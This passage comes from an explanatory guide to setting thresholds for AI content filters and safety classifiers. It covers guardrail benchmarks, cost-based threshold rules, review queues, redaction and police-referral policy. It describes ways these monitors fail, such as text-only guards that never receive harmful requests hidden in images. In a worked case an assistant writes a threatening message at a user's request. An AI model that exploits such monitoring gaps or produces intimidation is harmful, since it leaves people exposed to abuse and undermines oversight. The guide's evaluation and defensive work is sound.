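Part of the decline occurs because half of the texts violate the strict policy but only a quarter violate the loose one. That difference alone would lower a classifier's F1 score from 0.83 to 0.69 if its recall stayed at 85 percent and its false positive rate at 20 percent. This drop is close to Qwen3Guard's.

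FlexGuard lost much less on the same texts, probably because Ding and colleagues trained it to score severity. An ordinary guard may be equally sure that a mild insult and a threat break its policy, so raising the threshold won't reliably let the insult through while still stopping the threat. The comparison favours FlexGuard because its training used the same severity levels as the benchmark, but it still suggests that an operator who loosens a policy may need a different guard as well as a different threshold.

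### Commercial guardrails

Buyers of a commercial filter have little independent evidence to go on. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compared several products on harmless and harmful prompts. The table gives F1 scores for two sets of each kind:

| Product | PHTest (harmless but looks unsafe) | Awesome ChatGPT Prompts (ordinary) | SAGE (harmful) | WildJailbreak (harmful) |
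|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.162 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.922 | 0.785 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.835 | 0.608 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.904 | 0.843 |

Azure scored perfectly on PHTest but poorly on SAGE, as would a filter that hardly ever flags anything. Bedrock did well on SAGE but very badly on the ordinary prompts. If all of those prompts are harmless, its F1 of 0.112 means it flagged about 94 percent of them. Many of them ask a chatbot to play a role, which a filter may misclassify as a jailbreak.

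Kumar and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that stronger protection often makes a product less usable. GPT-4o, prompted with a detailed policy, scored higher than Bedrock on all four sets, so better protection did not require more false alarms. But GPT-4o took more than a second per text, compared with about 0.2 seconds for Bedrock.

The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products in the table. They report F1 rather than recall at a common false positive rate, so some of the differences may come from the products' settings. They also tested 2025 versions, and suppliers have probably changed their filters since. The results are a good reason to test a product on both kinds of text, but they are a weak basis for choosing one today.

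### Validation on the operator's own traffic

A sound test needs two labelled samples, one for choosing the temperature and the threshold, and another used only to measure the result. If the tester used the same sample for both, the result would look too good, because the threshold would fit chance features of that sample. All conversations from one customer should go into the same sample, since people repeat themselves.

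The harmless texts should come from a random sample of real traffic. When violations are rare, reviewers can measure the false positive rate by reading only the flagged replies. Suppose the classifier flags 1,030 of 100,000 random replies, and reviewers find that 30 of the flags are correct. The other 1,000 are false positives, so the rate is 1.0 percent. A few dozen missed violations among the 98,970 unflagged replies would hardly change that figure.

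Recall is harder to measure because a random sample contains so few violations. If the classifier catches 80 of 100 known violations, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall still runs from 71 to 87 percent. The tester can collect more violations through user complaints, other classifiers and the weighted sampling described earlier. The tester can't estimate recall solely from violations that reached reviewers because this classifier flagged them, since the result would always be 100 percent.

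An overall figure can also hide a weak category or language. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, Iris caught 78.6 percent of all harmful requests but only 61.1 percent of those about chemical weapons. In Wang and Li's tests on ToxicChat, NemoGuard's F1 fell from 0.756 in English to 0.510 in Chinese, while that of Qwen3Guard 8B, in its more lenient mode, fell only from 0.828 to 0.787. *Exstill* (2026), a chip developer's paper that compares guards in six languages, found that Llama Guard 4 trailed a guard a third of its size by 13 to 15 F1 points in English and by more in the other languages.

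Finally, the tester has to run the classifier together with the model it guards, because the share of requests it flags can overstate how many harmful replies it prevents. Suppose people send an assistant 1,000 requests for abusive messages, and the model refuses 900 of them without the classifier. A classifier that flags 850 of the requests prevents only 50 of the 100 abusive replies if the model would have refused the other 800 anyway.

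A guard can also flag a safe response because the prompt was unsafe. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompts, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 points for WildGuard. It hardly changed for NemoGuard, which uses a separate template for judging responses. A polite refusal is a safe response to an unsafe prompt, so an output filter with this fault could block refusals that the operator wants.

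Some classifiers miss harmful content because they never receive it. In an experiment in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text-only guards blocked none of 100 harmful requests hidden in images and none of 200 harmless requests in the same format, because the system dropped the image before calling them. The travel agency's tester should therefore put some of the abusive and harmless test messages in attachments and screenshots, and check the logs to see what the classifier received.

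## Choosing the threshold

The tests so far give the travel agency several possible operating points for its harassment filter. To choose one, somebody has to decide how many harmless replies are worth blocking to stop one harassing reply. Testing can't determine that number, but once it is chosen, a short formula converts it into a threshold.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a reply violates the policy. C_FN is the cost of a miss, meaning a violation that gets through, and C_FP is the cost of a false block. Letting the reply through has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. The operator should block the reply when

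p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

threshold = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false block. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives the reverse example, where a false block is four times as bad as a miss and the threshold is 0.8.

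*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that costs need not be money and can include wasted time or the severity of an illness. But the operator has to measure them all from the same baseline. Elkan gives the example of a well-known bank loan dataset that fails to do this. It sets the cost of refusing a loan at 1 for a good customer and 0 for a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases.

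A filter's operator could make a similar mistake with reviewers' time. If a person checks every flag, each check costs r whether the flag is correct or wrong, so the threshold becomes (C_FP + r) / (C_FP + C_FN).

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. If the probabilities are overconfident, a fixed cost threshold no longer guarantees any error rate, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes. Alternatively, the tester can add up the costs at every candidate threshold on a labelled sample and choose the threshold with the lowest total, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes. The sample must have the same share of violations as real traffic, or the tester must weight it to match.

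### A million replies

Consider a million replies, of which 63 per 100,000 are harassing, about the rate for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. That makes 630 violations and 999,370 acceptable replies. The two operating points in this table are invented:

| | Point A (lower threshold) | Point B (higher threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Violations caught | 567 | 378 |
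| Violations missed | 63 | 252 |
| Acceptable replies blocked | 9,994 | 999 |
| Precision | 5% | 27% |

At point A, the filter blocks only one acceptable reply in 100, but about 19 in 20 blocks are mistakes because there are 1,586 acceptable replies for every violation.

Moving from B to A catches 189 more violations but blocks about 9,000 more acceptable replies, or about 48 for each extra violation. A can therefore be the better choice despite its low precision, but only if missing a violation is worse than blocking about 48 acceptable replies. Only 2 percent of the extra blocked replies are violations, which matches the cost rule's threshold for a ratio of 48 (1/49). A's overall precision of 5 percent overstates the precision of the extra blocks because it includes violations that B also catches.

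By the same arithmetic, B is better than no filter if a miss is more than 2.6 times as bad as a false block, and blocking every reply is better than A only if a miss is more than about 15,700 times as bad.

### The slope of the ROC curve

On a ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, the cost rule becomes a rule about steepness. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show that two operating points have the same expected cost when the line between them has this slope:

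slope = (C_FP × share of acceptable replies) / (C_FN × share of violations)

The operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as the curve is steeper than this slope. Between B and A, recall rises by 0.30 and the false positive rate by 0.009, so the slope is 33. Dividing 1,586 by 33 gives the break-even ratio of 48 again.

Prevalence appears in this formula but not in the cost rule, where p already accounts for it. If harassment were ten times rarer, A would be better only if a miss were worse than about 476 false blocks. The same filter may therefore need different thresholds in two products, even if their operators agree on how harmful each kind of error is.

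Elkan also shows how to correct a probability for a change in prevalence. In terms of odds, p / (1 − p), the formula is

new odds = old odds × (prevalence odds in real traffic / prevalence odds in the test set)

Suppose a filter is calibrated on a benchmark in which half the texts are violations, and it gives a reply a score of 0.99, which is odds of 99 to 1. If the real rate is 63 violations per 100,000 replies, the probability that this reply is a violation is only about 6 percent. To act at a real probability of 2 percent, the operator has to set the threshold at 0.97 on the benchmark's scale. This correction assumes that violations look the same in the benchmark and in deployment, and that acceptable replies do too. That may not hold if the benchmark's harmless texts are tidier than real chats.

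*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports error rates for moderation models on medical queries. Small versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both blocked more than 98 percent of harmful queries, but Llama Guard wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of harmless clinical ones and ShieldGemma 1.3 percent. On these figures, there is little reason to choose Llama Guard. OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46 percent of harmful queries but wrongly blocked almost no harmless ones. If 63 per 100,000 queries in real use were harmful, ShieldGemma would be better than OpenAI's service only if missing a harmful query were more than about 40 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

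### Caps, minimums and review capacity

Many operators choose a threshold without stating how bad each kind of error is. Under the Neyman-Pearson rule, which comes from statistical testing, the operator caps the false positive rate and then maximises recall. In the example, a 1 percent cap gives A and a 0.1 percent cap gives B. The rule suits an operator who has promised users few interruptions, or whose managers can agree on a tolerable rate of false blocks but not on how bad harassment is. However, the cap does not depend on prevalence. If harassment became ten times rarer, a 1 percent cap would still allow about 10,000 false blocks per million replies while catching 57 violations instead of 567.

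An operator can instead require a minimum recall and take the highest threshold that achieves it. This suits a category for which a law, a contract or the operator's own policy requires a minimum level of protection. The method doesn't limit false blocks, so somebody has to check that their number is acceptable. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) includes an extreme version that sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful text. A single text with an unusually low score can then cause many false blocks. Even if the filter catches all of 100 known violations, it could still miss about 3 percent of others.

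For filters that act without a human check, *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) suggested maximizing recall while keeping precision at least as high as that of human moderators. If human moderators have a precision of 90 percent, neither A nor B qualifies for automatic blocking.

When people review the flags, their time may limit how many flags the system can raise. Point A produces 10,561 flags per million replies, too many for a team that can read 5,000. Provost and Fawcett show that an operator can reach any point between two thresholds by choosing between them at random for each reply. Using A for 39 percent of replies and B for the rest would produce about 5,000 flags and catch about 453 violations. A single threshold between A and B would usually do at least as well, and it would treat similar replies alike.

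A limit based on review capacity makes sense in the short term, while the number of reviewers is fixed. But if a wave of abuse doubles the number of violations, the operator has to raise the threshold to keep the queue at 5,000, just when more people need protection. (The operator can also send only a middle band of scores to reviewers.)

### Why maximum F1 misleads

Maximising F1 implicitly sets how much false positives weigh against false negatives, even though it may look like a neutral compromise between precision and recall. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved that for calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. The threshold therefore depends on how good the classifier is and how common violations are, but not on how much harm they do.

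A third invented point, C, has a recall of 97 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. The table shows how the best choice depends on the test set:

| | B | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 if half the texts are violations | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| F1 at 63 violations per 100,000 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Acceptable replies blocked per million | 999 | 9,994 | 49,969 |

On the balanced benchmark, C has the highest F1. In real use, it blocks about 40,000 more acceptable replies than A and catches only 44 more violations, so it is better than A only if missing a violation does more harm than blocking about 900 acceptable replies. The benchmark results don't show this because the benchmark has one acceptable text for every violation, while real traffic has 1,586.

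Ding and colleagues offer two ways to set FlexGuard's threshold. One uses fixed scores of 20, 40 and 60 out of 100 for strict, moderate and loose policies, and the other picks the threshold that maximises F1 on a validation set. Half of the texts in their benchmark are harmless, so operators should not expect a threshold that maximises F1 on it to suit ordinary traffic. Ding and colleagues advise users to recalibrate thresholds for their own setting.

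Maximising F1 on real traffic avoids the problem of the balanced benchmark but has other odd effects. Lipton and colleagues show that if a classifier gives every text the same score, expected F1 is highest when it flags everything. They also show that whether a text is flagged can depend on the other texts in the batch. A text with a 0.1 probability of being a violation is flagged if it has the highest score in its batch, but not if nearly all the others have 0.5. It would be hard to explain to a user why other people's messages affected whether the filter blocked theirs.

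Some testers use F2 instead because it gives more weight to recall. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, derive the costs implied by any such measure. If F is the best achievable value of F-beta, maximising it is equivalent to minimising total cost with

cost of a miss = 1 + β² − F, and cost of a false block = F

For F2, β is 2 and the threshold is F/5. On real traffic, B has an F2 of 0.48 and A has 0.22, so choosing by F2 also means choosing B. F1 and F2 are better for comparing classifiers on one fixed test set, or for collecting texts for people to label, than for deciding whose replies to block.

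### Allowing for a small sample

The tester has only estimates of recall and the false positive rate, so a threshold that just meets a limit on the test sample may fail to meet it in use. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and set each threshold so that the observed false positive rate was at most 5 percent. The true rate exceeded 5 percent in about half of the datasets.

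Their remedy is to choose on the confidence limit instead of the observed rate. The tester scores n acceptable replies that played no part in training the filter. Let m be the number above the threshold, α the cap and δ the accepted chance of breaking it. The tester takes the lowest threshold at which

sum from j = 0 to m of (n choose j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j) ≤ δ

The left side is the chance of seeing m or fewer flags if the true rate were exactly at the cap. With 10,000 replies, a cap of 1 percent and a δ of 5 percent, the threshold may flag at most 83 replies, even though 1 percent of 10,000 is 100. A threshold that flags no replies can pass only if the sample has at least log δ / log(1 − α) replies. At the same δ, that is 299 replies for a cap of 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent.

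The same calculation works for a minimum recall, using known violations in place of acceptable replies. To be 95 percent sure of a recall of at least 90 percent, a tester with 100 known violations must choose a threshold that misses at most four.

Conformal risk control usually gives a weaker guarantee from the same data. The tester chooses the highest threshold at which

(misses in the sample + 1) / (sample size + 1) ≤ target

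With 100 violations and a target miss rate of 10 percent, the conformal guarantee allows nine misses, while the stricter guarantee allows four. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that the conformal guarantee holds on average over all the samples the tester could have drawn, while the stricter one holds for all but a chosen share of them, such as 5 percent. The conformal guarantee may be enough for an operator who sets many thresholds and resets them often. The stricter one is safer for a single threshold that will stay in place for a year.

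The tester also has to define the target carefully when violations are rare. At 63 violations per 100,000 replies, the operator could meet a target of no more than 1 percent of all replies being missed violations without any filter. A target of at most 10 missed violations per 100,000 replies would rule out B, which misses 25, and allow A, which misses 6.

Some formulas need far too much data for a target that small. One of the bounds in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) adds √(log(2/δ) / 2n) to the observed risk. With that bound, a tester would need about 184 million labelled replies, even with no misses, to show at 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 10 per 100,000. An exact binomial calculation needs about 30,000. Both assume that the sample and future traffic come from the same distribution.

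Sampling error also affects the comparison between A and B. If the 30-point gain in recall from B to A comes from 100 known violations, its 95 percent interval runs from about 21 to 40 points, so the break-even ratio could be anywhere from 36 to 67. An operator who puts the ratio at 100 can still choose A without more data, but one who puts it at 50 can't be sure which point is better.

Costs can be uncertain in the same way. In an example from Provost and Fawcett, a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250. A miss therefore costs 10 to 25 times as much as a false alarm, and B is the better point over that whole range.

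### Who bears the costs

A false block leaves the user without an answer, and they may spend a few minutes rephrasing the request. *TWGuard* (2026), a paper on a filter for Taiwan, reports from field use that false positives can considerably worsen the user's experience and raise the company's maintenance costs.

A miss often harms somebody outside the conversation. When an assistant writes an abusive message about a colleague, the user may be satisfied, and the colleague isn't counted in the company's satisfaction figures. A company that counts only complaints and lost customers will therefore tend to underestimate this harm. It may also overlook how false blocks are distributed. Spread over 48 users, 48 false blocks are a nuisance, but they make the product useless to one user who writes in an unfamiliar dialect and receives them all.

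In other settings, a false positive may be worse than a miss. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) assumed this for edits to the encyclopedia and tried weighting false positives from 1 to 50 times as heavily as misses. With weights above 30, the best threshold on its data was 1, so the classifier could no longer separate vandalism from ordinary edits.

An operator could ask people to choose between concrete outcomes instead of putting a number on the harm of harassment. For example, staff, users and people who have been harassed could each see examples of blocked harmless replies and abusive messages, then say whether they would accept 48 of the former to stop one of the latter. If the number they would accept ranges from 10 to 500, the operator has at least learned that people disagree about the values behind the choice between A and B, which a larger test set would not settle.

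### Objections to a single scale

Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, object that assigning costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral". One moral objection is that harms to different people do not simply add up. Perhaps no number of small inconveniences to users can outweigh a threat that makes somebody afraid to go home, because no single user loses anything comparable.

The usual reply is that every threshold implies a ratio, whether or not anybody has written it down. The table gives the ratios for some common rules in the running example:

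| Rule | Threshold on a calibrated probability | False blocks that one miss is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Default threshold of 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Maximum F1 on real traffic | 0.19 | 4 |
| Maximum F2 on real traffic | 0.10 | 9 |
| Youden index | 0.0006 | 1,586 |
| Maximum F1 on a balanced benchmark | 0.0006 | about 1,700 |

The Youden index is recall minus the false positive rate. *Beyond Red-Teaming* used it to set thresholds on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. Feng and colleagues mention a way to avoid estimating how serious each kind of error is, which is to weight errors on each class in inverse proportion to how common the class is. This gives the same threshold as the Youden index. But the relative weight of a missed harassing reply then doubles whenever harassment becomes half as common, regardless of the harm to the person who receives it.

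Named settings can also hide the ratio. Wang and Li give example thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which they label low, medium and high. If the scores are calibrated to the operator's traffic, using these thresholds means treating a miss as being as bad as 2.3, 1 and 0.4 false blocks, respectively. The labels are confusing because 0.7 is labelled high, but Wang and Li describe high sensitivity as acting on weaker signals, which requires a lower threshold. An operator should test a few borderline texts to see whether a higher setting blocks more or fewer of them.

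The reply shows that the operator must make a trade-off, but not that it should do so by adding up the harm to everyone. The operator could instead set fixed limits for the gravest categories and use that method only for the rest. For example, it might require 95 percent recall for threats that include somebody's home address, however many false blocks result. If users complained about over-blocking, staff could then raise the threshold for insults but not for threats.

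Fixed limits also imply a ratio at any given prevalence, and they can't be absolute, because an operator who refused to risk any missed threat for convenience would have to block every reply. Still, a fixed limit keeps a minority's safety from being gradually traded away, and that seems worth some loss of efficiency for a few severe categories.

### Redaction thresholds

The cost rule applies to redaction too, with a missed personal detail in place of a missed violation and a wrong removal in place of a false block. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that each record can have its own threshold if costs differ between records. There seem to be no published costs for different kinds of personal data, so these are invented:

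| Detail | Wrong removals that one miss is worth | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account number | 500 | 0.002 |
| Home address | 100 | 0.01 |
| Full name | 20 | 0.05 |
| First name alone | 2 | 0.33 |

A tool that follows this table masks a string of digits that has a 5 percent chance of being a bank account number, but leaves a word that has a 5 percent chance of being a first name. A single threshold for both would either expose bank account numbers or mask every word that might be a first name, such as "Will" or "Grace".

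The harm from a wrong removal also depends on where the text goes. Masking a booking reference may cause no trouble in a stored log, but it could make a reply to a customer useless. The travel agency could therefore use lower thresholds for its logs than for its letters.

Very low thresholds are hard to check. If a score of 0.002 is accurate, one in 500 strings with that score is a bank number, and a tester has to label about 5,000 of them to find ten. A pattern check, such as verifying the check digits that many account numbers contain, may be an easier way to separate real numbers from other strings.

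The rule also treats each detail separately, but the harm may depend on several together. Masking 19 of a name's 20 mentions still reveals the name, so the tool should make one decision for all 20. An age, a job and a town may each be harmless alone, but the harm from leaving one visible depends on whether the others are visible too.

### Thresholds for each category

Categories differ in prevalence as well as in harm. The next table uses the rates that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.4 and assumes, for simplicity, that the filter has the same two operating points in every category:

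| Category | Violations per 100,000 | A is better if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63 | 48 false blocks |
| Hate | 39 | 77 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 650 |

An operator who considers one miss as bad as 100 false blocks in all three categories should use A for harassment and hate but B for extremism. If the operator considers an extremist reply ten times as harmful as a harassing or hateful one, A is right for all three. Real classifiers also differ in accuracy from one category to another, so the tester needs a separate curve for each.

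False positives from separate filters add up. If each of ten filters wrongly blocks 1 percent of acceptable replies and their mistakes are independent, together they block 9.6 percent. To keep the total near 1 percent, each would need a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent. Equal rates are rarely best, because an extra false block may prevent much more harm in one category than in another. Under the cost rule, the operator sets each filter's rate by giving a false block the same weight in every category and letting the weight of a miss vary.

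Filters often wrongly block the same replies. A quoted slur may trigger both the harassment filter and the hate filter, but the user loses only one reply. The tester should therefore run all the filters on the same sample of acceptable replies and count how many replies at least one filter blocks. The count should also include blocks by input filters.

Rare categories may have too few known violations to support a threshold of their own. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses a similar problem in the commands that AI agents send to tools. It gives each kind of field in a command its own threshold and risk budget, and combines kinds with too little data into one high-risk group with a shared threshold. A moderation team could group rare, severe categories this way, but it would wrongly block more output in the milder ones.

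Confidence limits also need adjusting when there are many categories. If an operator sets ten thresholds, each with a 5 percent chance of breaking its limit, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will, assuming the samples are independent. To keep the overall chance below 5 percent, the operator can allow each threshold a 0.5 percent chance. With a minimum recall of 90 percent, the smallest usable sample then rises from 29 known violations per category to 51.

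## Escalation and checks after launch

A filter with a single threshold must pass or block every reply, including those it can't classify reliably. An operator with reviewers can hold the doubtful replies for them to read.

### The review band

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should hand over a decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class version of Chow's rule, in which either kind of error carries a penalty of 1 and handing over carries a penalty of c. The classifier decides only if the probability of a violation is below c or above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it hands over every case with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

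For a harassment filter, the two errors rarely cost the same. Suppose that reviewers never make mistakes, so a review costs c whatever the reply turns out to be. Review is the cheapest option when c is below the expected costs of both passing the reply (p × C_FN) and blocking it ((1 − p) × C_FP), which means

c / C_FN < p < 1 − c / C_FP

If the operator assigns a loss of 1 to a false block, 50 to a miss and 0.25 to a review, the review band runs from a violation probability of 0.005 to 0.75. With a single threshold and no review, the operator would block everything above 1/51, or about 0.02. Reviewers therefore catch violations below 0.02 that would have been allowed, and release acceptable replies above it that would have been blocked. If the loss from a review exceeded 50/51, the band would disappear, because either allowing or blocking would have a lower expected loss at every probability.

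Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are known, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates had large errors. The lower end of the band is especially unreliable because such low probabilities are hard to check. For operators who can't state their error costs, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes limits on the share of items that go to review. The method searches inward from both ends of the ROC curve until it meets those limits.

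### Reviewers who make mistakes

Let m be the share of violations that a reviewer wrongly passes and f the share of acceptable replies that a reviewer wrongly blocks. A review then costs c + p × m × C_FN + (1 − p) × f × C_FP, and the ends of the band become

lower end = (c + f × C_FP) / ((1 − m) × C_FN + f × C_FP)

upper end = ((1 − f) × C_FP − c) / ((1 − f) × C_FP + m × C_FN)

If reviewers pass 10 percent of violations and block 5 percent of acceptable replies, the band shrinks to between 0.007 and 0.12. The upper end falls this far because a missed violation carries a large loss. For a reply with a violation probability of 0.5, the expected loss from a reviewer's miss alone is 2.5, compared with 0.5 for blocking the reply unread. Requiring two independent reviewers to clear each reply would raise the upper end to about 0.29, even with twice the loss assigned to reading.

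Delay has a similar effect. Few chat users will wait an hour for an answer, so reviewers often see a reply only after the user has received it. If a late but accurate review undoes only half the harm of a violation, m is 0.5 and the band runs from 0.01 to 0.03. Holding replies for review is more practical for the travel agency's emails than for a live chat.

### More doubtful replies than people can read

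The next table groups a million replies by the filter's calibrated probability. The counts are invented and include 630 violations. The last two columns show what the operator should do with unlimited reviewers and with a team that can read only 4,000 replies.

| Probability | Replies | Violations | Unlimited reviewers | Team of limited size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.007 | 989,500 | 90 | Pass | Pass |
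| 0.007 to 0.012 | 5,000 | 45 | Review | Pass |
| 0.012 to 0.076 | 4,000 | 120 | Review | Review |
| 0.076 to 0.12 | 500 | 45 | Review | Block |
| Above 0.12 | 1,000 | 330 | Block | Block |

The operator finds the narrower band by raising c in the formulas until the queue fits, which here happens at c = 0.5. Cutting the queue from 9,500 to 4,000 lets 36 more harassing replies through and blocks about 185 more acceptable ones.

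The replies that drop out at the lower end are the least productive to read because one in 111 is a violation, compared with one in 33 in the middle group. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns in Chow's original rule.

If reviewers block 5 percent of the 9,290 acceptable replies in the full queue, they make about 465 false blocks and only 189 correct ones. A second person should therefore check the reviewers' blocks.

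### A second model before the humans

A slower, more capable model can read the queue first and clear the easy cases. Suppose it clears 7,000 of the 9,290 acceptable replies and wrongly clears 10 of the 210 violations. Reviewers then have 2,490 replies to read, which is within their capacity. Compared with having reviewers read the full queue, only nine more violations get through, and reviewers wrongly block about 350 fewer replies because they see fewer acceptable ones.

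The second model should clear a reply only if the probability of a violation, given both models' verdicts, is below the lower end of the band, which is about 0.001 in this example. The tester has to measure that probability on replies from the queue, since a model that does well on ordinary traffic may do badly on the cases that were hard for the filter. Two models with similar training may also miss the same disguised threats.

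Faulkner and colleagues found that the benefit of a second check depends on the first filter. They gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples from other datasets and asked it whether guard models' verdicts were right. Accepting its corrections would have raised Granite Guardian's accuracy from 58 to 84 percent. Qwen3Guard's accuracy would have risen from 68 to at most 79 percent, and the version of the check that reached 79 percent helped on only 6 of 13 datasets.

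### Matching the action to the case

Blocking is only one possible response, and the cost of acting wrongly varies widely:

| Action | Suitable case | Harm if the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate the reply | The model added an insult that nobody requested | A few seconds' delay |
| Mask a detail | A useful reply contains somebody's private number | The user loses a detail they needed |
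| Warn the user | A message to a colleague is harsh but borderline | The user feels accused |
| Block the reply | The user asked for abuse | The user gets no answer |
| Review the account | The user repeatedly seeks abuse of one person | Staff read private chats or suspend an innocent user |
| Refer to an authority | Somebody appears to be in imminent danger | Police question an innocent person |

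Each action needs its own threshold because C_FP differs between actions. If an unnecessary regeneration costs 0.05 and a miss costs 50, the operator can regenerate any reply with a probability above 0.001. The filter must also check the new reply. An account review is appropriate only when the user caused the problem. If the model insults a customer who made a polite request, the operator has no reason to investigate that customer.

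### A harassment case

Suppose an employee of the travel agency asks the assistant to reply to a customer who left a bad review, and says he wants to scare her. The assistant writes, "We know which week your house will be empty." The filter gives the reply a probability of 0.08 and the second model does not clear it, so the employee sees a notice that the reply is awaiting review.

The reviewer reads the whole conversation, confirms the violation and blocks the reply. Because the employee asked for an intimidating message, the reviewer passes the account to a senior colleague, who finds two similar earlier messages. Both had scored below 0.007, and the employee had sent one of them to another customer. The agency suspends the employee's access, contacts both customers and preserves the records in case either customer goes to the police. The senior colleague also decides whether anybody is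 in imminent danger and writes down why.

The employee can appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. After the appeal, the agency tells the customers the outcome and closes the case. The tester adds the two missed messages to the set of known violations but not to the random sample used to estimate prevalence.

### A personal data leak

Suppose a customer complains that a stranger phoned her about a hotel room. The assistant had given him her number and home address. The tester checks the log and finds that a database search returned her booking along with his.

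The agency first disables that search, then looks through old replies for other customers' details and finds 14 similar cases. It asks the recipients to delete what they received. The customer also asks the agency to remove her data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company normally has one month to respond to such a request. The agency may have to keep her invoice for tax purposes, but it can delete her details from the assistant's search index, the chat logs and any test set made from them. It should tell her what it has kept and why.

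The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Sending one customer's address to another probably qualifies. The company must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, for example because a customer is hiding from a violent former partner, the company must also tell the people affected. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify the authority only when the risk is high, so a company should check which rules are in force. Either deadline is short enough that suspected leaks need to be reviewed ahead of the general queue.

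If the number had come from the model's training data, it would be less clear that a breach of security had occurred. The agency could not delete the number from a supplier's model, but it could report the leak to the supplier and block the number in its own output filter. It should then repeat the original prompt hundreds of times, because a single reply without the number is weak evidence that the block works.

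The case closes when the customer has her answer, the agency has made any required notifications, and a new test with planted records finds no leak through the repaired search.

### When to tell the police

Reviewers can usually settle a harassment case by reading the reply. But they cannot tell from a chat whether its writer will attack somebody, so they cannot provide the perfect review that Chow's rule assumes. The relevant probability is also different, because a user who has certainly broken the rules may still be very unlikely to hurt anybody.

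Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that software flags 90 of them and one in 10,000 of the other users. Reviewers then have to assess about 10,000 innocent users and 90 dangerous ones. Even if the operator accepts ten false referrals for each correct one, the reviewers have to dismiss 91 percent of the innocent users without dismissing any of the 90 dangerous ones.

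In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, but managers decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, the same user killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself.

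In a letter to Canada's AI minister that month, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers had considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to refer it. They had not found "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI then required for a referral. Its newer criteria no longer require a user to mention a target, a means and a time before OpenAI refers an account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer this one.

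She dated the work on these criteria to "several months ago", which suggests it began before the shooting. If the new criteria were in use by then, rechecking earlier bans might have brought the account back to the reviewers' attention in time. An operator that loosens a referral rule should therefore apply it to recent closed cases as well as new ones. The ban also did not end the user's access, because she had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

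In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) set out the current process. Trained staff assess flagged accounts and can dismiss the case, ban the user or ask for a more detailed review. A small number of cases are investigated further using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

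OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals to law enforcement between July and September, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to charges, so we cannot tell from this number whether the new threshold is too high or too low. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing those details.

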